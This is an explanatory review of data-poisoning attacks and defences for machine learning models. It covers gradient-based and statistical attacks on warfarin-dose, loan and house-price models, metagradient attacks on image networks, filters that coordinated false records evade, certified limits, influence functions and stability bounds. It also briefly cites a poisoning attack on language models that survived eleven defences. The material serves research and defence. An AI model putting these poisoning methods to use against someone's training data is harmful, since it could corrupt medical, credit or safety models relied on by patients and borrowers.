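With the five false records at $x=0.5$, $y=0$, the gradient is $-0.018$ for each record. Moving all five to $x=0.6$ should lower the slope by about 0.009, from 0.476 to 0.467, and retraining gives 0.466. The estimate is accurate only for small moves, so the attacker takes a short step, retrains, calculates a new gradient and repeats until the damage stops growing.

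Biggio and colleagues derived their gradient in this way, and later researchers applied the method to other models and goals. In 2015 Mei and Zhu borrowed from machine teaching, which studies how to choose examples that lead a learner to a known model. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) describes their problem as a search for the smallest change to the training set that produces weights the attacker has chosen in advance. For example, someone contributing data to a credit model might want late payments to count for less. Mei and Zhu tested their attack on logistic regression with one spam dataset, and the poisoned data produced weights close to an artificial target.

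According to Costa and colleagues, Carnerero-Cano and others found in 2021 that a developer who tunes the penalty on large weights using poisoned data chooses a stronger penalty as the number of false records grows. The stronger penalty limits the attack, but it also pushes the weights towards zero, so the model makes less use of the genuine features.

### Warfarin doses and loan rates

Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues published poisoning attacks on health-care models in 2015. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues tested computed attacks on models that predict a number instead of a class. One model predicted the weekly dose for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from their personal details, genetic tests and other medication. Others predicted the interest rates of loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform, and the sale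 prices of houses.

They used 1,400 records from each dataset and split them equally between training, validation and testing, so each model learned from fewer than 500 genuine records. Poisoning rates ranged from 4% to 20%. The paper defines the rate as the false records' share of the whole poisoned set, but labels some results with the ratio of false to clean records. At the top rate, the number of false records may therefore be either 20% or 25% of the number of clean ones.

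In a yes-or-no problem the attacker can only flip a label, but when the label is a number, the attacker can adjust it along with the features. Jagielski and colleagues started most false labels at the end of the permitted range furthest from the true value and let the algorithm move them. Their attack produced up to 6.83 times the error of one they had adapted from earlier work on classifiers. The poisoned model's mean squared error was up to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

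The paper also converts the errors into warfarin doses, using the two most popular kinds of penalised linear regression. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, and LASSO penalises their absolute sizes, which sets many of them to zero. At the 20% poisoning rate, the doses changed as follows.

| Share of patients | Dose change with ridge, at least | Dose change with LASSO, at least |
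|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The paper describes some of these figures as averages, but its table lists quantiles. With LASSO, the doses of half the patients changed by about 139% or more. Changes of more than 100% must be increases, unless the model predicted a negative dose. A patient on the median dose of 30 mg a week would get about 72 mg after a 139% increase. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the doses still changed by 75% or more.

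Doctors check the clotting time of patients on warfarin with regular blood tests, so a model that more than doubled so many doses would probably not stay in use for long. The dataset was also easy to poison because the model had to estimate 167 weights, one for each feature after processing, from fewer than 500 genuine patients. The results show how much about a hundred poisoned records can influence a small medical model. Jagielski and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks, so the results are less informative about a contributor who wants to raise the doses of one group and leave the rest alone.

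The loan model suffered less than the house model. With labels scaled from 0 to 1, the strongest optimised attack on the LASSO model at the 20% rate left a mean squared error of 0.038 for loans and 0.369 for houses, or typical errors of about 19% and 61% of the full label range. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the shape of the data explains the difference. A straight-line formula fitted the loans badly even before the attack, and genuine loans already lay far from it in many directions. A false loan at the edge of the permitted range was therefore not much further from the line than some real ones, and pulled it only slightly harder. Because this resistance came from a model that was already inaccurate, it is not a reason to favour the model. In the slope example, all the genuine records lay exactly on the line, which is the best case for an attacker.

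The researchers then repeated the attacks as if they could not see the real training set. They designed the false records using a substitute set from the same source, then added them to the real one. The optimised attacks on the warfarin and loan models caused 3% to 30% more error than those designed with the real data. A perfect search would rarely do better with substitute data, so these gains probably come from searches that stopped at a local maximum and from chance differences between the five runs. The results for house prices were less consistent. The substitute attack caused 78% more error than the original with LASSO and 52% less with ridge.

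An attacker may not need optimisation. Jagielski and colleagues noticed that the most damaging records lay near the corners of the permitted range, where many features take their highest or lowest values, so they designed a simpler statistical attack. It requires only the averages and correlations of the training data and the ability to query the model. Against the LASSO model, it produced false loan records in about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds for the optimised attack, and did 11% more damage. It was usually somewhat weaker against the other models. The same paper introduced TRIM, a defence that trains the model on the records with the smallest errors.

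### Neural networks and metagradients

The Hessian shortcut is exact only when the loss is bowl-shaped and training ends at its lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of one. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian also has a trillion entries and may have no inverse. Attacks that used approximations did little harm to the overall accuracy of large networks, which for a time seemed naturally resistant to poisoning.

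Training is a long series of calculations, each of which changes the model's weights slightly. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used the chain rule to trace the effect of a false record more directly, through every one of these changes. The result is a metagradient, the gradient of the finished model's performance with respect to a choice made before training.

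Memory had been the obstacle, because the calculation runs backwards through training and needs the network's state at every step. Engstrom and colleagues save only some of the states and recreate the others by rerunning parts of the training, with all random choices fixed. For a run of 1,024 steps, one version of the scheme stores roughly 20 states at a time and takes about as much computation as 11 training runs. Small changes to the data also often had erratic effects on a standard network, and the metagradients were sometimes infinite. The researchers changed the network so that it responded more smoothly, with little loss of accuracy.

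On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack lowered accuracy on new images from 92% to 78%. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%), and every pixel had to stay within its normal range. The strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. A larger drop had been reported for the earlier attack, but in tests that allowed pixel values no real image could contain.

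A real attacker cannot choose the victim's network. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poisoned images into the training set of an ordinary network, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack therefore kept most of its effect, although both networks were trained on the same genuine images, all of which the attacker had seen. The experiment did not test medical scans, which are larger and often come in smaller collections. But the failure of earlier attacks is no longer a reason for confidence, because they seem to have failed for lack of a good gradient.

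### How bad could the worst attack be?

A limit on the damage any attack could do is more useful to a lender than a good attack found by a researcher. In 2026, Costa and colleagues looked for such a limit for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty guarantees that each training set has exactly one best set of weights, so the attacker can replace the developer's training problem with the condition that the gradient of the training objective is zero. That condition is still hard to handle, because it contains the S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities and multiplies unknown features by unknown weights.

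Their reformulation removes the curve. For a record with loss $\phi(t)=\ln(1+e^t)$, where $t$ measures how far the model leans towards the wrong answer, they add a variable $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and use the inequality

$$\phi(t)+\phi^*(\alpha)-\alpha t\ge 0,\qquad \phi^*(\alpha)=\alpha\ln\alpha+(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

The left side is zero only when $\alpha$ equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. Costa and colleagues require the sum of these gaps over all the records to be no more than zero. No gap can be negative, so every gap must be zero and every $\alpha$ must equal that probability. After a further change of variables, the only difficult terms left are products of two unknowns. A solver can bound each product and tighten the bounds by dividing the problem into smaller and smaller regions.

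Costa and colleagues tried eight datasets, adding false records equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the clean count. An ordinary local search was enough to find damaging attacks, usually in less than a second. One dataset, of breast cancer biopsies, had about 205 genuine training records. Adding 10 false records lowered the model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and adding 41 lowered it by 9.9 points. In spam detection, accuracy fell by 26 points at the 5% rate. The researchers suggest that a model is harder to damage when its correct decisions are far from the threshold, but they did not test this explanation.

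The method was less successful at proving how much damage an attack could do. All 128 runs of the solver reached the one-hour time limit without proving that any attack was the worst possible. For the biopsies at 5%, the new method showed that no attack could raise the loss on the clean training data to more than 62% above the level reached by the best attack found. The older formulation could only rule out attacks more than 227% worse. This is progress on a small problem, but the limit applies to the training loss and does not measure how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

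Loan files would be harder still, because they contain categories, such as the purpose of a loan, that can't be changed in small steps. Costa and colleagues report that Guedes-Ayala and others included categories in a 2025 attack on ridge regression, but could find a proven optimum only for toy examples.

### What the attacker must know and control

Most of these experiments assume a white-box attacker. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker the complete training set. They called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but defended it as a way to study the worst case. The substitute-data results suggest that secrecy about individual records offers little protection. But the attackers in those experiments still knew the features and the training method, and their substitute data came from the same population as the real data. A bank in a joint training scheme would probably know the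 features and could use its own loans as the substitute. Its customers may differ from those of the other banks, and none of these experiments measured how much that would weaken the attack.

Controlling enough records is often the harder requirement. The Public Safety Assessment is based on about 750,000 cases, so an attacker adding 4% more would have to put almost 30,000 invented defendants into government files. In a collection of 2,000 scans, 4% is only 80, which a single hospital could easily supply.

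The experiments also give attackers more freedom over the contents of a record than they might have in practice. Costa and colleagues let false biopsies take values that no laboratory would report, such as fractions on a scale of whole numbers. But they fixed the false labels in advance, half in each class, and an attacker who could choose the labels might do more damage. A developer who checks the data before training may also notice records near the corners of the permitted range. For example, a borrower could have the highest income, the largest debts and the most late payments in the file. Each entry would be valid, but few genuine borrowers look like that.

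## Filtering out suspicious records, 2008 to 2021

Data filtering, which many papers call data sanitisation, means looking for unusual records and deleting them before training. It assumes that poisoned records are unusual, because a record that resembles all the others should barely change the model and so would be of little use to an attacker. The ten invented defaults cast doubt on this assumption, because none of them was unusual on its own, but most experiments supported it for about ten years.

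Nelson and colleagues proposed an early defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), alongside their attack on SpamBayes. The developer trains the spam filter on 20 messages, trains it again with the suspect message added, and compares the number of mistakes on 50 other messages. After five rounds with different samples, the developer rejects the message if it caused too many extra mistakes on average. In a small test, adding a dictionary message always reduced the average number of legitimate messages recognised by at least 6.8, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4, so any cut-off between those figures caught every attack message with no false alarms.

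RONI could not distinguish the targeted attacks from ordinary spam. Those attacks aim at one future message, so they may cause no extra mistakes on the messages the developer already has. RONI would have the same problem with the district's borrowers, who hold 40 of the lender's 10,000 loans. A random sample of 50 loans has an 82% chance of containing none of theirs, and an invented default would then look harmless. RONI is also slow. Screening 10,000 loans takes about 50,000 rounds of training, which is practical for logistic regression but not for a neural network that analyses scans.

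### Scoring how unusual a record is

Most other filters score each record by how unusual it is, and the developer deletes the highest-scoring records in each class. The main versions differ in what they measure. In the table, $\mu_y$ is the average feature vector of all records with label $y$, and $B$ holds the few directions that account for most of the data.

| Filter | What makes a record suspicious | Score |
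|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | It is far from the average record with the same label | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ |
| Slab | It is far from that average along the line joining the two class centres | $\lvert(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ |
| Nearest neighbours | Few other records are close to it | Distance to the fifth-nearest record |
| Training loss | A model trained on the whole file predicts it badly | $\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)$ |
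| Low-rank projection | It breaks the usual relationships between features | $\lVert x-BB^\top x\rVert$ |

Suppose borrowers who default have four more late payments on average than those who repay, and both groups have the same average income. A very rich borrower who repaid is far from the centre of the repaid loans. The slab filter still gives this record a score of zero if its number of late payments is average for that group, because income does not separate the two classes. The low-rank filter would flag a large loan with tiny monthly payments, because loan size and monthly payments normally rise together.

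All of these filters also delete genuine records. If nobody has attacked the data, a lender that removes the most suspicious 5% of 10,000 loans loses 500 genuine records. The filters may also remove a larger share of the records from small groups of borrowers.

The early attacks were easy to filter out. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested several filters against optimised attacks that were not designed to look normal. In one experiment, a model learned to tell handwritten 7s from 1s using 800 images. Adding false images equal to 20% of the clean count raised its error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the better filters reduced it to about 7%. On a spam dataset, the same rate of poisoning raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and filtering reduced it to about 11.4%.

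These filters learned what normal records look like from a separate set of trusted records as large as the training set. Few developers would have such a set. A model trained on the trusted set alone should have had an error of about 3.7% on the digits, lower than the error with the filter.

Paudice and colleagues also found that a weaker attack could do more harm than an optimised one once the developer used a filter. On the spam data, flipping the labels of random emails produced an 18.0% error with no filter, slightly less than the optimised attack. With a filter, the error was 14.9% for label flipping and 11.6% for the optimised attack. Mislabelled real emails are closer to the rest of the data than the extreme records an optimiser produces.

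### A limit on what can get through

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang therefore looked for a limit on the damage any attack could do to a model trained on filtered data (*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2017).

Let $D$ be the $n$ genuine records. The attacker adds $qn$ false ones, so the poisoning rate $q$ is the ratio of false records to genuine ones. Let $F$ be the set of all possible records that would pass the filter, and $P_F$ the false records that do pass. The developer trains a model $\hat\theta$ on the records that pass, capping the size of the weights instead of applying the usual penalty.

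The aim is to limit $\mathbf{L}(\hat\theta)$, the model's average loss on future cases. This should be close to its average loss on the genuine training records. No loss is negative, so adding the losses of the false records can only raise the figure:

$$\mathbf{L}(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{D}\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\;\le\;\frac1n\Big[\sum_{D}\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)+\sum_{P_F}\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

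Training chose $\hat\theta$ to make the total in brackets as small as possible, so any other permitted model $\theta$ has a total at least as high. For a given $\theta$, none of the false records can have a higher loss than the worst record that would pass the filter, and there are at most $qn$ of them. Therefore

$$\mathbf{L}(\hat\theta)\;\lesssim\;\frac1n\sum_{D}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;q\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

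The worst-case loss is at most the average loss on clean data plus the poisoning rate times the largest loss of any record that passes the filter. This holds for every permitted $\theta$, so the developer can search for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit.

The result is approximate because it depends on two assumptions. First, the training set is large enough, and the model simple enough, for the loss on genuine training records to predict the loss on future cases. Second, the filter deletes so few important genuine records that keeping them all would produce much the same model. Without the second assumption, $\hat\theta$ might not minimise the total in brackets, which includes every genuine record.

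If a model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data, the poisoning rate is 3%, and no record that passes the filter has a loss above 2, the limit is $0.05+0.03\times2=0.11$. If a looser filter passes records with a loss of up to 10, the limit rises to $0.05+0.03\times10=0.35$. Support vector machines use a loss that is at least 1 for every wrong decision, so at most 11% or 35% of their decisions would be wrong. With no filter and no bounds on the features, the largest loss is infinite and the formula gives no limit. A stricter filter lowers the limit but deletes more genuine records, which makes the second assumption less likely to hold.

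Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal filter, which combined the distance and slab rules and used the true class centres. They ran it on two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. Even when the attacker added false records equal to 30% of the clean count, the certified error was at most 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. No attack they tried raised the actual error above 4%.

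The same kind of filter failed on text. The researchers trained a model on 25,000 IMDB film reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Adding 3% false reviews raised its error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the number of features, one for each of 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable.

A simplified calculation shows why having so many features helps the attacker. If a dataset has $d$ independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical genuine record is about $\sqrt d$ from the centre, which is 4.5 for 20 features and 299 for 89,527. A distance filter has to let ordinary records through, so it must also accept a false record that is average in nearly every feature but extremely far from the centre in one direction. The slab filter limits this distance only along the line between the class centres.

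### When the filter learns from poisoned data

A real developer does not know the true class centres and has to estimate them from the same file that the attacker poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with filters that used estimated centres. At poisoning rates up to 5%, they could certify that both models were safe. At 30%, the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the animals, up from about 1% on each.

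The false records had shifted the class centres that the filter relied on. In a simple example with one feature, the genuine records of one class are centred on 0, and the filter deletes anything more than 3 units from the estimated centre. If the attacker adds false records equal to 30% of the genuine ones, all at the value $z$, the centre moves to $0.3z/1.3$, and the false records pass at any value up to 3.9. At a 3% rate they pass only up to 3.09, so the attacker gains almost nothing. The slab filter is easier to move, because shifting a class centre also turns the line between the two centres. At the 30% rate, the attack on the digits turned that line far enough for false records to pass well outside the region that the ideal filter allowed.

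The certificate is of limited use to a lender with a suspect file, because computing it requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues intended it for the design stage, when a developer can test a filter on datasets known to be clean. The certificate also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which rules out neural networks.

### Coordinated records

A year later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2021) did the most to weaken confidence in filtering. It presented attacks designed to evade all five filters in the table at once. The attacker added false records equal to 3% of the number of clean ones, without knowing which filter the developer would use. The developer then deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class and trained a support vector machine on the rest. Even with the filter that worked best against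 the attack, the error rose from 3% to 24% on a set of emails from the energy company Enron and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The same filters had defeated every earlier attack that the researchers tried.

In the Enron experiment, 3% is 124 false emails. The filters deleted about 213 emails, so at least 89 of them were genuine.

Koh and colleagues explain that outlier tests suit errors that occur independently, such as instrument faults, whereas an attacker can choose all the false records together. A false record that would look odd alone can look normal among similar ones. If six or more false records are nearly identical, the five neighbours that the nearest-neighbour filter uses to score each one are also false, so the score is close to zero however far the group is from the real data. The low-rank filter learns the common patterns in the file, and a large enough group of similar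 records becomes one of those patterns.

The training-loss filter fails because training on a group of invented records lowers the model's loss on them. In the earlier lending example, the loss on a default in the district was 2.30 before the attack. Adding one invented default lowers it to 2.10, and adding all ten lowers it to 1.27. Genuine defaults elsewhere still have a loss of 2.30. A lender that deleted the 5% of defaults with the highest loss would therefore delete about 50 real defaults and keep all ten invented ones.

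Koh and colleagues measured how much coordination matters by comparing two versions of one attack on the Enron data. The training-loss and low-rank filters kept the error to 11% or less against an earlier version, in which the false emails were spread out, but the error reached about 18% with the coordinated version.

Grouping the false records does not defeat the distance and slab filters in the same way, because at a 3% rate the class centres hardly move. Against those filters, the attacks used only false records inside the permitted region, so the damage depends on the size of that region, as the 2017 certificate implies. The attack that Koh and colleagues tried had almost no effect at 3% on the digits, which had a low certified error, but it raised the error on the dogs and fish from 1% to 8%.

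### Two points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, for some common models, an attacker loses no power by grouping the false records. Their theorem covers two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, and assumes a fixed filter that accepts any blend of two permitted records from the same class. Under those conditions, an attacker who can produce a model with some set of false records can produce the same model with the same number of records or fewer, placed at only two distinct points, one in each class.

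The proof relies on the fact that false records affect the trained model only through the sum of their pulls on the weights. In a support vector machine, a record that the model gets wrong pulls in proportion to its features. Two false records with the same label at 2 and 4 therefore have the same total pull as two at 3. A record at 3 is the average of the other two, so it passes the filter if they do. Logistic regression needs a weighted average, but the argument is similar. The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies, which makes little difference when there are many records.

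In practice, the developer fits the filter to the poisoned file, so the false records affect which records it removes. Koh and colleagues argue that this usually helps the attacker, because a group of false records tends to make its own location look more normal. Deleting exact duplicates would not prevent this, because slightly different copies have almost the same effect.

### How far the results apply

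In the main experiments, the attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training method. Without the test data, the strongest attack on the Enron emails produced an error of 19.0% instead of 23.7%, and the weakest produced 10.9% instead of 18.3%. When the attacker planned for a support vector machine and the developer used logistic regression, the training-loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other four filters still failed. Keeping its method secret could therefore give a lender some protection, although logistic regression is easy to guess in credit scoring.

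The attackers also controlled both features and labels. Koh and colleagues tested a weaker attack that added real emails with the wrong labels, and at a 3% rate it raised the error by only 2 percentage points. A hired annotator could therefore raise the average error much less than a lender or a hospital that can invent whole records.

All the models were linear, and the attacks had the largest effects on text. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets were more vulnerable because they had more features and their classes were harder to separate. A loan file has few features, which should make a lender's model less vulnerable, but borrowers who default are much harder to separate from those who repay than handwritten 1s are from 7s. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters more.

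In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) attacked models of interest rates on Lending Club loans and of heart disease. Their attacker balances the damage done against the risk of detection, since a developer who notices the attack may throw away the whole file. When the attacker put most weight on avoiding detection, most of the defences they tested, including Huber's loss and TRIM, left the model less accurate than no defence. This is probably partly because such a cautious attack does less harm, while a filter still deletes genuine records.

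They also found that methods that delete the records with the largest errors can fail suddenly. In an artificial example, TRIM stopped working when false records made up about 24% of the file, even though the developer knew exactly how many there were. They think the model had by then moved so far towards the false records that its errors on the genuine ones were at least as large. Their own filter, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and deletes records that lie too far from those predictions, given that uncertainty. It doesn't need an estimate of the number of false records, and it did better than most of its rivals when false records exceeded 20% to 30% of the file. Few contributors to a credit bureau could supply that large a share of the data, but one hospital in a small group might.

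Filtering has had similar problems in other fields. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that had an average success rate above 80% even after the defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poisoned files were valid programs that looked like normal ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data.

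Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. Even a detector with a perfect model of genuine records would accept an invented default from the district, because one in ten real borrowers there defaults. The only thing wrong with the ten invented defaults is that there are too many of them, which scoring records one at a time cannot reveal.

Information about where records came from might help identify suspicious ones. Koh and colleagues cite a 2008 method by Cretu and others that uses each record's arrival time, assuming that an attack will appear only in short periods. Ten defaults from one small district would be easy to notice if one contributor reported them all in the same month, but much harder if the contributor reported one a month for ten months.

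## Bounding the influence of one record, since 2017

The filters kept the ten invented defaults because each one, on its own, looked like a real loan. A developer can also measure how much each record changes the model, regardless of how the record looks. An influence function estimates this change after training, which helps an auditor look for the records behind a strange decision. A stability bound, set before training, limits the effect of every possible record, so it protects even a lender that never finds the false ones.

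### Estimating what a record did

The direct way to measure a record's effect on a model is to delete the record, retrain the model and compare the results. Checking 10,000 loans this way means training 10,000 more models. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians worked out how to estimate the effect without retraining, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted their method to modern machine learning.

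Let $F(\theta)$ be the training objective, including the penalty on large weights, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise it. Now give record $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and retrain. As in the attackers' gradient calculation, the slope must be zero at the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$:

$$\nabla F(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta_\epsilon;z)=0$$

The slope of $F$ was zero at the old minimum. For a small move it grows in proportion to the distance moved, so $\nabla F(\hat\theta_\epsilon)\approx H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $F$. Every record starts with weight $1/n$, so deleting one means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, which gives

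$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\frac1n\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z)$$

Koh and Liang point out that, for continuous data, following influence functions uphill produces the attack that Biggio and colleagues had derived in 2012.

In logistic regression the record's gradient is $(p-y)x$, so a loan has more influence when the forecast $p$ is further from the outcome $y$. It also has more influence when few other loans resemble it, because $H^{-1}$ is large in directions that few other loans constrain. Both can be true of loans from a small district.

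The formula closely estimates the effect of deleting one of the ten invented defaults. With the penalty $\lambda=0.001$ from the earlier example, the district's weight was 0.575. The gradient of an invented default is $0.165-1=-0.835$, and $nH$ is $50\times0.165\times0.835+10{,}010\times0.001\approx16.9$. Deleting the record should therefore lower the weight by $0.835/16.9=0.049$, close to the 0.050 drop found by retraining without it.

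For a model with $p$ weights and $n$ records, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, which is impractical for a large network. Koh and Liang instead solve one system of equations for the prediction under investigation, without building the matrix. Each training record then needs only its gradient and a simple multiplication. On logistic regression with 55,000 handwritten digits and 7,840 weights, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

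### What influence scores can find

One of Koh and Liang's experiments resembles a poisoning attack by deletion. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers deleted the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, about 0.1% of the data, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The new model made wrong predictions for many children.

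The model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then calculated the influence of every training record on the prediction for one child whom the model had misclassified. The four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. An auditor would learn from this that the model's predictions for children depended on four people, but could not tell from the file that someone had deleted 20 others.

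Influence scores can also help staff decide which labels to check by hand. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same email. Checking the emails in this order found the wrong labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first. But these errors were random, whereas matching false records lower each other's influence scores, much as they lower each other's training loss.

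An attacker can use the same scores to choose which records to alter. Koh and Liang took an image network that distinguished dogs from fish and retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 photographs. They attacked each of 591 test images separately and could reverse the prediction for 335 of them (57%) by changing one training photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Changing two photographs reversed 77%, and changing ten reversed all but one. The last layer had about 2,000 weights, more than the number of training photographs, so the data constrained it poorly. Koh and Liang expected the attack to be harder with more training images. They also found that the altered photographs looked almost the same but the features that the last layer used had changed a lot, so a filter that checked those features might detect them.

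*Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence for models that learn from each record as it arrives. The developer applies the slab filter, then calculates the influence of each record that passes. If that influence is at least the average for recent records, the developer changes the record's features to reduce its influence. A lender that updates its model all year could use this check, but a contributor could raise the cut-off by sending many moderately influential records.

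### Adding up a group

Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital. Adding up the estimates for individual records can give a badly wrong answer. Without a penalty, the ten invented defaults raised the district's forecast from 10% to 28%. The influence function estimates that deleting one of them would lower the log-odds of default by 0.071. Multiplying by ten gives a drop of 0.71 and a forecast of 16%, but retraining without the ten records lowers the log-odds by 1.25 and restores the true 10%.

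The estimate is too low because it uses the Hessian of the poisoned model for every deletion. As the invented loans are removed, the remaining records constrain the district's weight less, so each further deletion has a larger effect. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested summed estimates for groups of records in real data. The estimates correlated well with the true effects but could differ greatly from them in size, so they are more useful for deciding which contributor to investigate first than for judging how much damage that contributor did. Logistic regression trains quickly, so a lender with 200 contributors can instead retrain the model 200 times, leaving out a different contributor each time.

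### A limit set before training

In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) studied how much a learning method's output can change when one training record changes. They wanted to know how well a model would perform on new cases, but the same reasoning also bounds what an attacker can do by tampering with a record.

Suppose an attacker replaces a genuine record $z$ with a false one $z'$. The training objective changes from $F$ to

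$$F'(\theta)=F(\theta)+\frac1n\big[\ell(\theta;z')-\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

Let $\hat\theta'$ be the weights that minimise $F'$. The slope of $F'$ is zero there, so the slope of $F$ at the same point must equal the difference between the slopes of the two losses, divided by $n$. If no record's loss has a slope steeper than $L$, that difference is at most $2L/n$. When the loss is convex, the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ also guarantees that the slope of $F$ at distance $r$ from its minimum is at least $\lambda r$. Together these facts give

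$$\lambda\,\lVert\hat\theta'-\hat\theta\rVert\le\frac{2L}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lVert\hat\theta'-\hat\theta\rVert\le\frac{2L}{\lambda n}$$

The bound holds for any false record whose loss has a slope of at most $L$. In logistic regression the slope is $|p-y|$ times the length of the feature vector, so $L$ is 1 if no feature vector is longer than 1.

With 10,000 loans, $\lambda=0.01$ and $L=1$, replacing one record can move the weights by at most $2/(0.01\times10{,}000)=0.02$. Since an applicant's feature vector has length at most 1, the applicant's score can also move by at most 0.02. The score here is the log-odds of repayment, and the lender from the earlier example approves anyone who scores above 1.39, which corresponds to a 20% risk of default. An applicant with a score of 1.89, a risk of about 13%, is 0.5 above the threshold. Changing that decision would take at least 25 replaced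 records, or 0.25% of the data.

Limiting the influence of one record also limits the influence of a group of records, because an attacker can replace them one at a time and the effects can at most add up. This doesn't require filtering the data or guessing which records are false.

With a million loans, one record can move the score by only 0.0002, but the attacker now needs 2,500 records, which is again 0.25%. If $g$ is the applicant's distance from the threshold, the decision is safe as long as the replaced share is below

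$$\frac{\lambda g}{2L}$$

The number of records doesn't appear in the bound. A larger file protects against a contributor who can supply only a fixed number of false records, but not against one who supplies a fixed share of it.

Two practical details weaken the result. The proof requires a penalty on every weight, but standard software often doesn't penalise the intercept, the model's baseline score. Feature vectors also need scaling. Twenty features that each run from 0 to 1 can form a vector of length 4.5, so the developer must divide them all by 4.5. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.01, this scaling has the same effect as making the penalty on the original features 20 times as strong.

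### What a stronger penalty costs

A lender could increase the safe share by choosing a larger $\lambda$, but the model would then learn less from genuine records too. With $\lambda=0.001$, the model already forecasts a default rate of only 16.5% in the small district, where the real rate is 28%. With $\lambda=0.01$ the forecast falls to 10.8%, so the lender would approve typical applicants there and lose an average of $600 on each loan.

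In return, the attack on the district becomes much harder. The attacker needs 108 invented defaults to push the forecast over 20% with $\lambda=0.01$, compared with 16 at the weaker setting. The same reasoning, applied to added records, guarantees safety against only 40. The guarantee is lower because the bound assumes that every false record has the greatest possible influence, whereas in practice a false record's influence shrinks as the model fits it better.

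Researchers have disagreed about whether a stronger penalty helps in practice. Koh and colleagues tested this in their work on evading filters. They designed poisoned emails for a model with penalty strength $\lambda=0.09$, added them at 3% of the clean count, and varied the developer's $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9. With the distance filter, error generally rose as the penalty grew stronger. Their explanation is that a heavily penalised model cannot fit both the genuine and the poisoned emails well, so it makes more mistakes on genuine ones. With the training-loss filter, a stronger penalty sometimes helped the developer, because it changed the model in a way that let the filter catch poisoned emails that had previously passed.

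Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) and confirmed it in a larger study, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023). In the 2023 experiments, a logistic regression learned to separate two kinds of image, such as 0s and 8s, from 5,000 training images, of which the attacker replaced up to 35%. The developer also had 500 or 1,000 trusted images and used them only to choose the strength of the penalty.

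The attacks did the most damage when the model had no penalty, or a penalty tuned before the attack. A very strong fixed penalty limited the damage but made the model less accurate on clean data. When the developer retuned the penalty's strength on the trusted images, the error rose only moderately under attack, and without an attack the model was about as accurate as one with no penalty. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights worked about as well as one on their squares, although the stability proof covers only squares.

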